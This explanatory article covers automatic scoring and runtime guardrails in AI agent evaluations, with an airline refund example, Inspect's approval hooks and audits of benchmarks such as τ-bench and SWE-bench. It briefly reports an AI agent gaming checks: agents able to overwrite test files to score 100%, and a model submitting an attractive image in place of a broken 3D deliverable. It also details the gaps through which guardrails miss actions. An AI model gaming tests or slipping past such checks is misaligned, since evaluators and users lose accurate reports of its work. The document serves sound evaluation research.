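# Automatic Scoring and Runtime Guardrails in AI Agent Evaluations

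## The parts of an agent evaluation and where automatic checks attach

An agent evaluation tests an AI system that takes actions. This system, called the agent, is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. A tool is ordinary software, such as a database query or a shell command, that the model calls by writing the tool's name and arguments. Evaluators put the agent in a simulated or sandboxed environment, such as a database, a website or a code repository. They give it a task, record what happens and score the record automatically.

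A trajectory is the full record of one run: the messages, tool calls, tool results and, where available, the agent's stated reasoning. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, generates thousands of trajectories in its safety evaluations, many of them dozens of pages long. Programs have to do most of the judging at that volume.

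A grader is any automatic procedure that turns a run into a score. Some graders compare a database with an expected state. Others, called language-model judges, are language models that receive the trajectory and grading instructions. A guardrail instead runs during the task and can allow, change or block an action before it takes effect, or escalate the decision to another check or a person.

### A simulated airline

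Customer service suits this kind of test because the rules are explicit and the actions leave traces in a database. One widely used benchmark is τ-bench, from June 2024. Its current edition is *𝜏³-Bench*, from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The original has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each, one language model plays the customer and the agent under test plays the support desk. The model playing the customer, known as the simulated user, receives an instruction describing what the customer wants. The agent receives the company's policy and tools for reading and changing the database, and has to learn what the customer wants through conversation.

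*Lost in Simulation* (2026) sets out two conditions for a successful run. The database must end in exactly the state the answer key prescribes, and the agent's replies must contain all the information the task calls for. A program checks the replies by searching for the expected strings.

The simulated user is a weak point in this design. *Lost in Simulation* argues that language models are unreliable stand-ins for human customers, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that people and simulated users behave differently on τ-bench. If the simulated customer omits a detail or gives up early, the agent can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability.

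The running example is a reduced version of τ-bench's airline domain. The agent has three tools, which look up a booking, cancel it and issue a refund. The policy allows refunds on flexible fares, but forbids them on basic economy fares more than 24 hours after booking. In the permitted-refund task, a customer wants to cancel a flexible ticket that cost $240. The agent should cancel the booking and refund the $240. In the forbidden-refund task, a customer bought a $240 basic economy ticket three days ago and wants to cancel only if the fare is refunded. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged.

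### One run from task to score

*Inspect*, open-source software that the UK AI Security Institute develops with Meridian Labs, builds an evaluation from a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds samples, each with an input (the customer's situation) and a target (the expected outcome). The solver produces the behavior under test. For an agent, it is a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. The scorer is the grader. Inspect calls the three parts together a task, so each of the two refund tasks would be a sample in Inspect.

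A run of the forbidden-refund task might go as follows. Inspect sends the model the policy, descriptions of the three tools and the customer's opening message. The model calls the lookup tool. Inspect runs the lookup, adds the result, a basic economy ticket booked three days earlier, to the conversation, and calls the model again. The model tells the customer that the fare is nonrefundable. The customer protests that somebody at the airport promised a refund. The model then either repeats the refusal or calls the refund tool. When the conversation ends, the scorer compares the database with the target and records a pass or a fail.

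Much of the outcome depends on that one call. *SABER* (2025) sorted the actions in τ-bench runs into mutating ones, which change the state of the world (such as issuing a refund), and ones that only gather information. In a regression on runs from three models, each additional deviation in the mutating actions cut the odds of success by 55 to 92% on the airline tasks and by 87 to 96% on the retail tasks. If an agent had an 80% chance of success (odds of four to one), the airline figures imply that a single deviation would lower it to somewhere between about 64% and about 24%. Part of this link comes from the grading, since the database check fails almost any run whose changes differ from the answer key.

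Inspect Evals' *Tau2* is a ready-made version of the benchmark's second edition that runs inside Inspect. Its airline scorer checks the agent's tool calls and uses a language model to judge whether the agent met goals written in plain language. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a success rate of 58.0% on the airline tasks in this version, compared with 62.5% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The standard error was 7.1 percentage points, so the two figures are compatible, but a single pass through so few tasks cannot distinguish between agents of similar ability.

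### Where code can attach to the run

A hook is a point in the run where the evaluation software calls additional code. In Inspect, the term refers only to lifecycle hooks, and there are separate mechanisms for code that decides how to handle tool calls and their results.

The earliest useful place for an automatic check is just before each call to the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Hooks* describes a lifecycle hook that can rewrite the messages, tool list and model settings at this point. In the airline example, the hook could withdraw the refund tool whenever the last lookup returned a nonrefundable fare. It could not judge a refund call, because the model would not yet have proposed one.

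Inspect applies an approval policy after the model proposes a tool call and before the call runs. The policy lists the approvers, which may be programs or people, and the tools each one covers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tool Approval* gives an approver five possible decisions: approve the call, modify its arguments, reject it, escalate it to the next approver, or terminate the run. An approver can therefore block the forbidden refund before any money moves. If an approver rejects a call, Inspect sends the model the reason and the run continues. The log keeps the model's original call even if an approver modifies it, so an evaluator can distinguish what the agent tried to do from what happened.

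After a tool runs, Inspect can send the result to a reviewer before returning it to the model. The reviewer may let the run continue, terminate it or escalate. It cannot reject the call, because the action, such as a refund, has already happened. Review at this stage is useful when the evidence exists only in the tool's output, such as a network request that succeeded when the sandbox should have stopped it. By default, when an approval policy is active, Inspect rejects a call that no approver covers but lets through a result that no reviewer covers.

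After the solver finishes, Inspect fires a hook, runs the scorer, and then fires another hook with the complete record.

Checks can also run days or months later on stored records. The UK AI Security Institute's *Reference* lists an Inspect command that scores a previous run. An evaluator who finds a mistake in an answer key can correct it and grade the old runs again, if the logs contain everything needed for grading. This can save many tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) because the agent doesn't have to run again. According to Inspect Evals, one pass through the airline tasks might use about 60 million tokens, even with a small model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* shows that scanners can also use the stored records to search finished trajectories for refusals, broken environments and similar problems.

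Other agent software has similar places to attach checks. OpenAI's agent library calls a hook immediately after each local tool runs, and Pydantic's *Hooks* describes code that can intercept and modify model requests and tool calls at every stage.

A guardrail needs a suitable mechanism as well as the right moment. If a lifecycle hook crashes, Inspect logs a warning and continues, which the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.hooks* says keeps a faulty hook from affecting the evaluation. (Errors that signal an exceeded limit are an exception, so that hooks can enforce limits.) This is sensible for code that draws charts, but a refund check built the same way would stop protecting anything once it crashed, and the warning would be the only sign. A crash in an approver or reviewer ends the run with an error. The hook that fires on each logged event also runs too late to block a refund, because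 Inspect logs a tool call only once the call is complete and the money has moved.

What automatic checks can cover also depends on which program runs the agent's loop. Evaluators often test finished products, such as the coding agent Claude Code, that execute their own tools. In these tests, Inspect applies its approval policy to each model response before the product receives it. The results of the product's own tools never pass through Inspect, so no reviewer can check them.

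Software faults can also let unapproved tool calls run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) records two such faults in Inspect, which the developers fixed in October 2026. Before the fixes, if an approver chose to modify a call but supplied no replacement, Inspect ran the original call. Tool calls that a model provider itself made on a remote server also ran without approval, even when an approval policy was active.

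### Measuring and enforcing

A grader measures a run without changing it, so an evaluator can apply several graders to one trajectory, discard a bad grader and try again. A guardrail enforces a rule by changing what happens next. The hamel.dev developer Q&A *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* places guardrails in the path between request and response, where a triggered check can lead the system to redact, refuse or regenerate an output.

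That difference affects what a score means. Suppose that in the forbidden-refund task the agent gives in to the customer and calls the refund tool. Without a guardrail, the refund goes through and the grader fails the run. With a guardrail, an approver rejects the call, Inspect sends the reason to the model, and the model goes back to refusing the refund. The database is unchanged, so the grader passes the run. Both grades are correct, but the pass measures the agent together with its guardrail, so it isn't evidence that the agent follows policy unaided. Guardrails can also lower a score, because one that wrongly blocks the permitted refund causes a competent agent's run to fail.

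The distinction between scoring and guardrails is less clear when software feeds a grade back into the run. Inspect's built-in agent can be set to allow the model more attempts after a wrong submission. The model then learns that its submission was wrong, a hint that no airline customer would give, and the final score includes the benefit of that hint.

### Four kinds of error

"False positive" can mean opposite errors when graders and guardrails run side by side. With a grader, "positive" normally means a pass, so a false positive is a failed run that received a passing score. With a guardrail, "positive" means that the check fired, so hamel.dev's *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs* uses "false positive" for a good output that a guardrail blocked. A manager who asks for fewer false positives is therefore asking for a stricter grader and a more lenient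 guardrail, so it is clearer to give the two errors separate names.

| Error | Definition | In the refund example | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| False pass | The grader scores a failed run as a success | The agent refunds the basic economy ticket and the grader records a pass | False positive |
| False fail | The grader scores a successful run as a failure | The agent correctly refunds the flexible ticket and the grader records a fail | False negative |
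| False block | The guardrail stops a permitted action | The guardrail rejects the refund on the flexible ticket | False positive |
| Miss | The guardrail lets a forbidden action through | The guardrail approves the refund on the basic economy ticket | False negative |

An error in one check does not imply an error in the other. For example, a guardrail can miss the forbidden refund while the grader, which reads the database afterward, correctly fails the run.

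Grader errors are common in the real airline tasks. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench airline set reports known faults in grading or task specification in 24 of the 50 tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the remaining 26 describes the faults in the excluded tasks: wrong passenger details, requests involving dates already past, and answer keys that require the agent to cancel flights the policy forbids canceling. An answer key that requires a forbidden cancellation gives a false pass to an agent that breaks the policy and a false fail to one that obeys it. Sierra has since corrected expected actions in the airline, retail and telecom tasks, using outside audits.

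Some false fails come from an answer key that is too narrow. Anthropic describes a run that "failed" the evaluation as written although the agent had found a better solution for the user. The database check could not have revealed this because it only compared the result with the expected state. Finding such a case requires a human label, which is a person's verdict on a run or a step, used as the standard for checking the grader.

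## Grading with tests and checks of the final state

Many graders use no language model. A unit test runs part of a program and checks the result. A state check compares the environment at the end of a run with an expected state, and a string match looks for particular text in the agent's answer. These graders cost little to run and, if the environment is stable, give the same verdict on the same run every time. But someone has to decide in advance what a successful run looks like, and many of the known errors come from that decision.

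### How the graders work

Unit tests are the usual way to grade coding agents. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, draws its tasks from resolved bug reports, or issues, in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch (a change to the code). OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task has two sets of tests, which the agent never sees. One set fails on the original code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue. The other set, the regression tests, passes both before and after the human fix and shows whether a patch has broken something else. The agent's patch must pass every test in both sets.

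String matching is common when the agent has to find information. The grader can require the whole answer to equal the expected text, or only require the answer to contain it. The second rule allows extra words, even if they change the answer's meaning. For example, a search for "refundable" accepts both "your ticket is refundable" and "your ticket is not refundable."

State checks work well for tasks like the two airline refunds. The check below copies the database from before the run, applies the changes a correct agent would make, and then compares the result with the database after the run.

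```python
def final_state_check(task, before, after):
    expected = copy(before)
    if task == "permitted refund":
        expected.bookings["flexible"].status = "canceled"
        expected.refunds["flexible"] = 240
    # forbidden refund: expected stays identical to before
    return after == expected
```

In the forbidden-refund task, the expected database is the same as the starting one. The check passes an agent that looks up the booking, finds a basic economy fare and refuses the refund. It also passes an agent that never replies, because neither agent changes the database.

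| Agent | Permitted refund | Forbidden refund |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the fare and follows the policy | Pass | Pass |
| Refunds every customer | Pass | Fail |
| Refuses every customer | Fail | Pass |
| Does nothing | Fail | Pass |

Adding a string match, as τ-bench does on some tasks, helps only a little. A check that the reply contains "nonrefundable" fails the silent agent, but it also fails a competent agent that writes "we can't refund this fare" and passes an agent that pastes the whole policy into its reply.

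### The do-nothing agent and other distorted scores

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for people who build or use such benchmarks. The checklist is based on two conditions. Task validity means an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the designers want to measure. A broken tool violates this condition because capable agents fail. Outcome validity means the grader reports a success if and only if the agent completed the task. A weak unit test violates this condition because wrong patches pass. Of ten widely used benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting of results.

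The best-known finding concerns τ-bench, where 38% of airline tasks and 6% of retail tasks are deliberately impossible requests, according to Zhu and colleagues. The correct outcome for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that returned empty responses scored 38% on the airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 35%. In *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a talk on the same work, Zhu compared the empty-response agent with o3-mini-high, a 2025 reasoning model that also scored 35%.

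An agent that does nothing also gets the same result every time it attempts a task. This helps it on pass^k, τ-bench's measure of reliability, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. An ordinary agent's pass^k falls as k grows because it occasionally fails, while the do-nothing agent's stays at 38% for any k.

An agent that scores 50% on the airline tasks may have passed only about 19% of the tasks that require it to do something. An idle agent would pass 38% of the tasks. If the agent passes all of those, its other successes make up 12 percentage points out of the remaining 62.

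Zhu and colleagues present the do-nothing result as a failure of task validity, since an agent that knows nothing about airline rules can pass. Yet in their assessment, τ-bench meets every task-validity item on the checklist and loses points for this flaw under outcome validity instead. A benchmark can evidently meet every task-validity item and still have a task-validity problem.

They measured similar distortions elsewhere:

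| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | A few tasks accept any reply that contains certain database text | An agent that outputs the whole database scores 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail tasks |
| WebArena (using websites) | String matching ignores irrelevant extra text, and a language-model judge accepts some empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
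| KernelBench (programs for graphics chips) | Random test inputs vary the numbers but not their arrangement in memory | 31 points too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | Live websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 browser tasks | 28 points too low on those browser tasks |
| CVE-Bench (attacking web software) | The grader looked for a delay command in a log without checking that it had run | 32.5 points too high |

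KernelBench also shows that a test can run correctly but measure almost nothing. One of its tasks computes relu(x − 2), which subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with zero. If the random inputs all lie between 0 and 1, the right answer is always zero, so a program that ignores its input and returns zeros passes. Another task takes the mean of a softmax, a function whose outputs always add up to 1, so the mean of n outputs is 1/n whatever the input.

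Errors in an answer key can make a leaderboard's rankings unreliable. BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries, had wrong reference queries in 11.65% of a 500-task sample. If a wrong key always reverses the verdict, an agent with a measured score p₀ has an expected true score of p₀(1 − e) + (1 − p₀)e, where e is the share of wrong keys. For the top system's 74.9%, this gives about 69%. Also accounting for sampling error, Zhu and colleagues estimated that the system's true rank could be anywhere from 1 to 13. The assumption is crude, since a wrong key can also fail both right and wrong answers, but the calculation shows that a lead of one or two points may be weak evidence that one system is better than another.

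Some of these flaws have been fixed. While CVE-Bench was still in development, Zhu and colleagues corrected its check for delay commands and removed a shortcut that let agents reach a supposedly forbidden server, which lowered success rates by another 10%. Sierra corrected expected actions in τ-bench, but that alone does not stop an idle agent from passing, because the correct final state for a forbidden refund is still an unchanged database.

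### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks left after software engineers screened 1,699 SWE-bench problems for unclear issues and unfair tests. The tests are still incomplete. Zhu and colleagues give an example from seaborn, a Python charting library, in which a curve-fitting function should handle missing values. The test covers only rows where both x and y are missing. One AI-written patch removes missing values from each column separately, so it passes the test but raises an error when one column has more missing values than the other.

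In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) estimated how often wrong patches pass the tests. They wrote extra tests for code that the original tests did not reach, then generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, moving it to fifth place.

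Adding more tests still cannot show whether a project would accept the code. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities of AI agents, published a comparison of SWE-bench Verified's tests with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project. It recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches covering 95 tasks; 265 of the patches had passed the automatic tests and 31 had failed. The patches came from agents running on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest.

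METR asked the maintainers to decide, much as in their normal work, whether to merge each patch or request changes, without telling them whether a person or a model had written it. The maintainers did not have the automatic checks that projects normally run on a proposed change. METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents.

To allow for disagreement among maintainers and changing standards, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. METR divided each merge rate by 68%, so an agent with a 34% merge rate would receive an adjusted score of 50%. The human patches all pass the tests, so the test scores needed no adjustment.

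After the adjustment, the maintainers' merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The gap was similar when METR counted any patch that the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to acceptable, so objections to minor details do not fully explain it.

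The evidence that the gap was growing was weaker. The merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the issue or had bugs of their own, others fixed it but broke other code, and a third group had poor code quality, such as wordy code or disregard for the project's conventions. Only the first two groups are false passes that the tests should have caught, because SWE-bench's tests were not designed to measure style.

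The reasons patches failed varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also judged more of its passing patches functionally wrong. With Claude 4 Opus, many failures shifted from failed tests to poor code quality alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote markedly lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

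METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and could not revise its work after feedback, as a human contributor normally would. METR thinks better prompting could also remove many of the quality problems. The models all date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may be different for current ones.

The calculation also assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. To check this, METR had them review the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and only one issue had a patch that the tests had wrongly rejected. This result is reassuring, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be almost 20%. If tests reject good patches more often than METR assumed, the real gap is smaller.

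### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI found many such rejections among the hardest tasks. In a February 2026 audit, it chose 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. It reported serious faults in the tests or task description in 59.4% of them. Of all 138 tasks, 35.5% had tests that required specific implementation details, 18.8% had tests that checked functions missing from the task description, and 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

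One task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a working patch that gives the function another name fails before any behavior is tested. Another task comes from a human patch that fixed three problems in the mathematics library SymPy, and its tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

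The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, not to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks number about 82 of the 500, so at least 16% of the benchmark is faulty even if every task outside the audit is sound.

Strict tests also reward models that have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task did not explicitly request, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks.

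Five months later OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 (27.4% of the total) were broken. In a parallel review, engineers, five per task, judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the task asks for a single space but the hidden test expects two.

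Besides overly strict tests, vague prompts and misleading prompts, OpenAI found tests that let incomplete work pass. Human reviewers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent-assisted review found it to be the main fault in 4.1%. By then, the best models had reached 80.3% on the benchmark. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 percentage points of that score must come from broken tasks.

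Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, extended the search for overly strict tests to whole benchmarks. Two language models read each task's description and tests, and a task was flagged if both models judged that the tests would reject some reasonable fix. This procedure caught 89% of the tasks already known to have overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of those known to have sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro. One flagged task is to stop a date field in the web framework Django from crashing when a user enters a huge year. The test accepts only the exact output "0-0-0", which does not appear in the task description.

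Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified and regraded 2,186 failed patches. Of these, 61% passed, which would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to the score of each of the top 30 entries. This is an upper bound, because a looser test also lets wrong patches through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, mostly on five tasks. In four of those five, the patches they inspected missed a related case that the original test had covered.

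Tightening tests can make them reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS team checked its own new tests, found 53 tasks with tests tied to the particular behavior of the human patch, and had to revise or remove them. The errors from weak tests and overly strict tests do not cancel out in a ranking, because they help and hurt different agents.

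*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) later repaired 391 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and discarded 89, leaving 642. The largest group of repairs, covering 228 tasks, fixed problems with the grading software or its environment, such as test runs that ran out of memory. Another 119 tasks tested for requirements that the instructions never stated. In one, the instructions told agents to use a folder's name, so agents that followed them reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample".

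The engineers generally added the missing requirement to the instructions and left the tests alone. When an audit had prompted such an edit, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the human patch wrote a solution from the new instructions. The edit went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. When the tests were too weak, the engineers usually discarded the task, so the repair added little test coverage to the remaining tasks. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the new set. Part of that score may reflect the clearer instructions, which make some tasks easier as well as fairer.

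### Choices in designing a check

A check should look for something only a competent agent would produce. In the forbidden-refund task, the final database doesn't contain this evidence, so the grader needs to find it in the trajectory, such as a lookup of the booking before the refusal. However, requiring particular steps fails an agent that reached the right decision by another valid route. Alternatively, the grader can give credit for the forbidden-refund task only if the agent also passes the permitted-refund task. An agent that does nothing or refuses every customer then scores zero on the pair.

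Many tasks have several correct solutions. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a query for the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, one reasonable query returns both and another returns only one. The designer can list every acceptable result, rewrite the question so that only one result is correct, or check a property that all correct results share. For example, a refund check might require that the payments total $240, however many there are. When designers do none of these, rule-based graders on web tasks mark many successful runs as failures.

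Detecting side effects requires checking more than the state the task was meant to change. A check of only the customer's booking would pass an agent that also canceled a stranger's flight. OSWorld has this weakness, according to Zhu and colleagues, because it examines only the parts of the computer that the task concerns. Comparing the whole database would detect the cancellation, provided the check ignores fields that change in every run, such as timestamps. Regression tests detect side effects in code. Neither method detects harm that leaves no trace in the final state, such as reading another passenger's details to the caller.

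A few dry runs expose many faults before any agent is evaluated. The reference solution should pass, and so should a correct solution by someone who has not seen it. An agent that does nothing should fail, as should one that outputs everything it can find. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues confirmed that the human patch passes all 642 tasks and an empty patch fails all of them. The practice was rare in 2025, when only one of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed reported a trivial agent's score. Dry runs do not cover every plausible wrong answer, so Yu and colleagues generated wrong patches on purpose. Dry runs also offer little protection against an agent that deliberately exploits the grader.

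A deterministic check is enough when the final state contains everything that matters and the designer can describe every acceptable version of it. The permitted refund nearly meets these conditions, since the database records both the booking and the $240. In the forbidden refund, much of what matters is in the conversation, where the agent should give the right reason in a way the customer can understand. A program can search that explanation for specific words, but a reader has to judge what it means.

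## Grading with a language model

Unlike a string match, a language-model judge can recognize that two differently worded refusals mean the same thing. But its verdict may also change with features unrelated to the task, such as how confident the agent sounds. The quality of its grading therefore depends heavily on what the evaluator shows it and asks it.

### What the judge reads

For the forbidden-refund task, the evaluator could show the judge the airline's policy, the conversation, the tool calls and their results, the final database and the agent's stated reasoning. The simulated customer's instruction also helps the judge distinguish the agent's mistakes from the simulated customer's departures from the script.

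The format of the trajectory shown to a judge matters as well as its contents. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) presents open-source software for testing judges. The software can turn a trajectory into a compact list of tool calls and results, or a version that also includes the agent's reasoning. The compact list costs less and gives the agent little room to embellish, but a judge that sees only tool calls cannot tell whether the agent explained its refusal to the customer.

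*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) takes the strict position that the judge should grade signals recorded in external systems, not the transcript in which the agent narrates its own work. This works for the booking and the $240, which the database records. The explanation to the customer exists only in the transcript, so a judge grading the forbidden refund has to read at least the messages.

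### Writing the rubric

The grading instructions usually contain a rubric, a list of criteria that the run should meet. A first attempt for the forbidden refund might be a single question:

```text
Did the agent handle the customer's request correctly and professionally?
Answer PASS or FAIL.
```

The judge has to guess what "correctly" means here. Some airlines make goodwill exceptions, so a judge without the policy might accept a refund that this airline forbids. "Professionally" adds a question about tone, and a charming agent could gain a pass from it. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) warns that a judge can produce a plausible score without fully understanding the policy, the risks or the tool calls that a task requires, and argues that people should set the scoring rules and the evidence requirements. A second version does so:

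```text
Policy: Flexible fares are refundable. Basic economy fares are not
refundable more than 24 hours after booking.

Use the messages, tool calls and tool results as evidence. If the agent
says it did something, that does not show that it did.

1. Did the agent look up the booking before it decided?
2. Did the agent tell the customer that no refund is possible?
3. Did the agent give the correct reason, a basic economy fare booked
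   more than 24 hours ago?

For each question, quote the evidence, then answer YES, NO or CANNOT TELL.
On the last line write GRADE: PASS if every answer is YES, GRADE: FAIL if
any answer is NO, and GRADE: UNCLEAR otherwise.
```

The rubric doesn't cover whether money moved, because the state check already checks that. If the evaluator requires a pass from both graders, an agent that explains the policy perfectly and then gives in will fail the state check, and an agent that never replies will fail the rubric. Question 1 requires the agent to use the lookup, but no other tool shows the fare, so no competent agent should fail because of this requirement.

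Yes-or-no criteria are one of three common formats. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) contrasts them with asking a judge to choose the better of two outputs or to rate one output on a numerical scale. Separate criteria are useful because they show which requirement an agent failed. Scale AI also uses them for open-ended tasks where judges do badly if asked for a direct verdict, because the same judges can still answer simple questions written by people.

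### Grading steps and combining verdicts

The judge can grade the whole run or each step. Step grading shows where a run went wrong, which helps a developer fix the agent. However, a step can look fine in isolation and still be wrong, so the judge also needs the preceding steps. For example, a refund call for $240 is correct or forbidden depending on what the earlier lookup returned.

Step verdicts are also hard to combine into one score for the run. If a single rejected step fails the run, a judge that wrongly rejects 5% of good steps, with independent errors, would fail about 40% of flawless ten-step runs. If the evaluator averages the steps instead, an agent can make nine harmless lookups and one forbidden refund and still score 90%.

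The same problem arises with rubric items. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the rubric items, yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work from an employee. In another test on Epoch's tasks, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), all six models also fell short of Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. An average is useful for tracking progress, but the share of runs that meet every essential criterion is closer to what a user wants to know.

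Software then has to extract the verdict from the judge's reply. In Inspect, the evaluator supplies a text pattern, which must match the format requested in the instructions. A pattern that accepts the word "PASS" anywhere could count "the agent would PASS if it had checked the fare" as a passing grade. The rubric above requires a labeled last line to prevent this. If the pattern accepts only PASS or FAIL, "GRADE: UNCLEAR" doesn't match, and Inspect treats the run as unscored.

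Several judges can grade the same work and vote on the verdict. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes a test in which a panel of three judges grades each piece of work criterion by criterion. If three judges were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. But judges that read the same misleading text tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote cannot correct an error that most of the panel shares.

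### Judges that inspect the environment

A judge can be an agent with tools. In the airline example, it could query the database and might find that a refund went to the wrong passenger, even if the evaluator had not thought to include that field in the prompt. The evaluator should give the judge read-only access or a copy of the database so that it cannot alter the evidence.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a language-model judge for the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation. The judge opens the agent's files and a paid professional's files in real applications, inspects both as a client would, and decides whether the client would accept the agent's work.

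In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model it delivered was untextured and misshapen. A judge can detect the substitution only by opening the 3D model and examining its geometry. This is difficult for a language model because it requires skill with professional software, where current agents are weakest, so the judge shares the limitations of the agents it grades. The Center for AI Safety still relies on human graders, partly because this judge gave two newer models success rates more than twice as high as human graders did.

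### When the judge returns no verdict

A judge's reply may contain no readable grade, or the service that runs the judge may fail. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* for Inspect treats these failures differently from formatting errors by the agent. If the agent's answer does not follow the requested format, the built-in scorers count it as incorrect. If Inspect cannot extract a grade from the judge's reply, it records the run as unscored, keeps the reply in the log and leaves the run out of the success rate.

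A crash in the scoring code or a persistent API failure counts as an error. By default, Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first error. If the evaluator has set it to continue, Inspect omits the failed run from the success rate.

The UK AI Security Institute gives an example with four runs: one correct, one incorrect, one with a scoring error and one with an unreadable grade. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2, because only two runs have verdicts. If the third run had instead crashed while the agent was still working, the evaluator could have Inspect score the partial work, and a verdict of "incorrect" would lower the accuracy to 1/3.

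With more runs, the treatment of missing verdicts can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, two agents each attempt 100 tasks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 60 | 56 |
| Failed | 40 | 30 |
| Unscored | 0 | 14 |
| Success rate if unscored runs are dropped | 60.0% | 65.1% |
| Success rate if unscored runs count as failures | 60.0% | 56.0% |
| Success rate if unscored runs count as passes | 60.0% | 70.0% |

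Agent B leads by five points under one rule and trails by four under another. Dropping the unscored runs assumes that they succeeded as often as the rest, which is doubtful if, for example, the judge tends to return no score for very long trajectories and agents produce those mostly when they are stuck. Counting the runs as failures penalizes the agent for the judge's errors. Reporting the number of unscored runs alongside the success rate lets readers work out the range of possible success rates, here from 56 to 70%.

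It is better for the evaluator to obtain the missing verdicts by grading the stored records again and asking a person to label any that still have none. Only the unscored runs should be regraded, since regrading failures until some pass would inflate the score. Inspect's built-in judges make only one request each, even if the grade is unreadable. Inspect's setting for retrying errors doesn't help, because an unscored run is not an error. When that setting does apply, it can rerun the agent as well as the judge, which produces a different run.

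Repeated attempts can hide a missing verdict. If an agent attempts a task twice, and the judge passes one attempt and returns nothing usable for the other, Inspect's default averaging gives the task a full pass and reports zero unscored samples. The missing verdict is visible only in the scores of the individual attempts.

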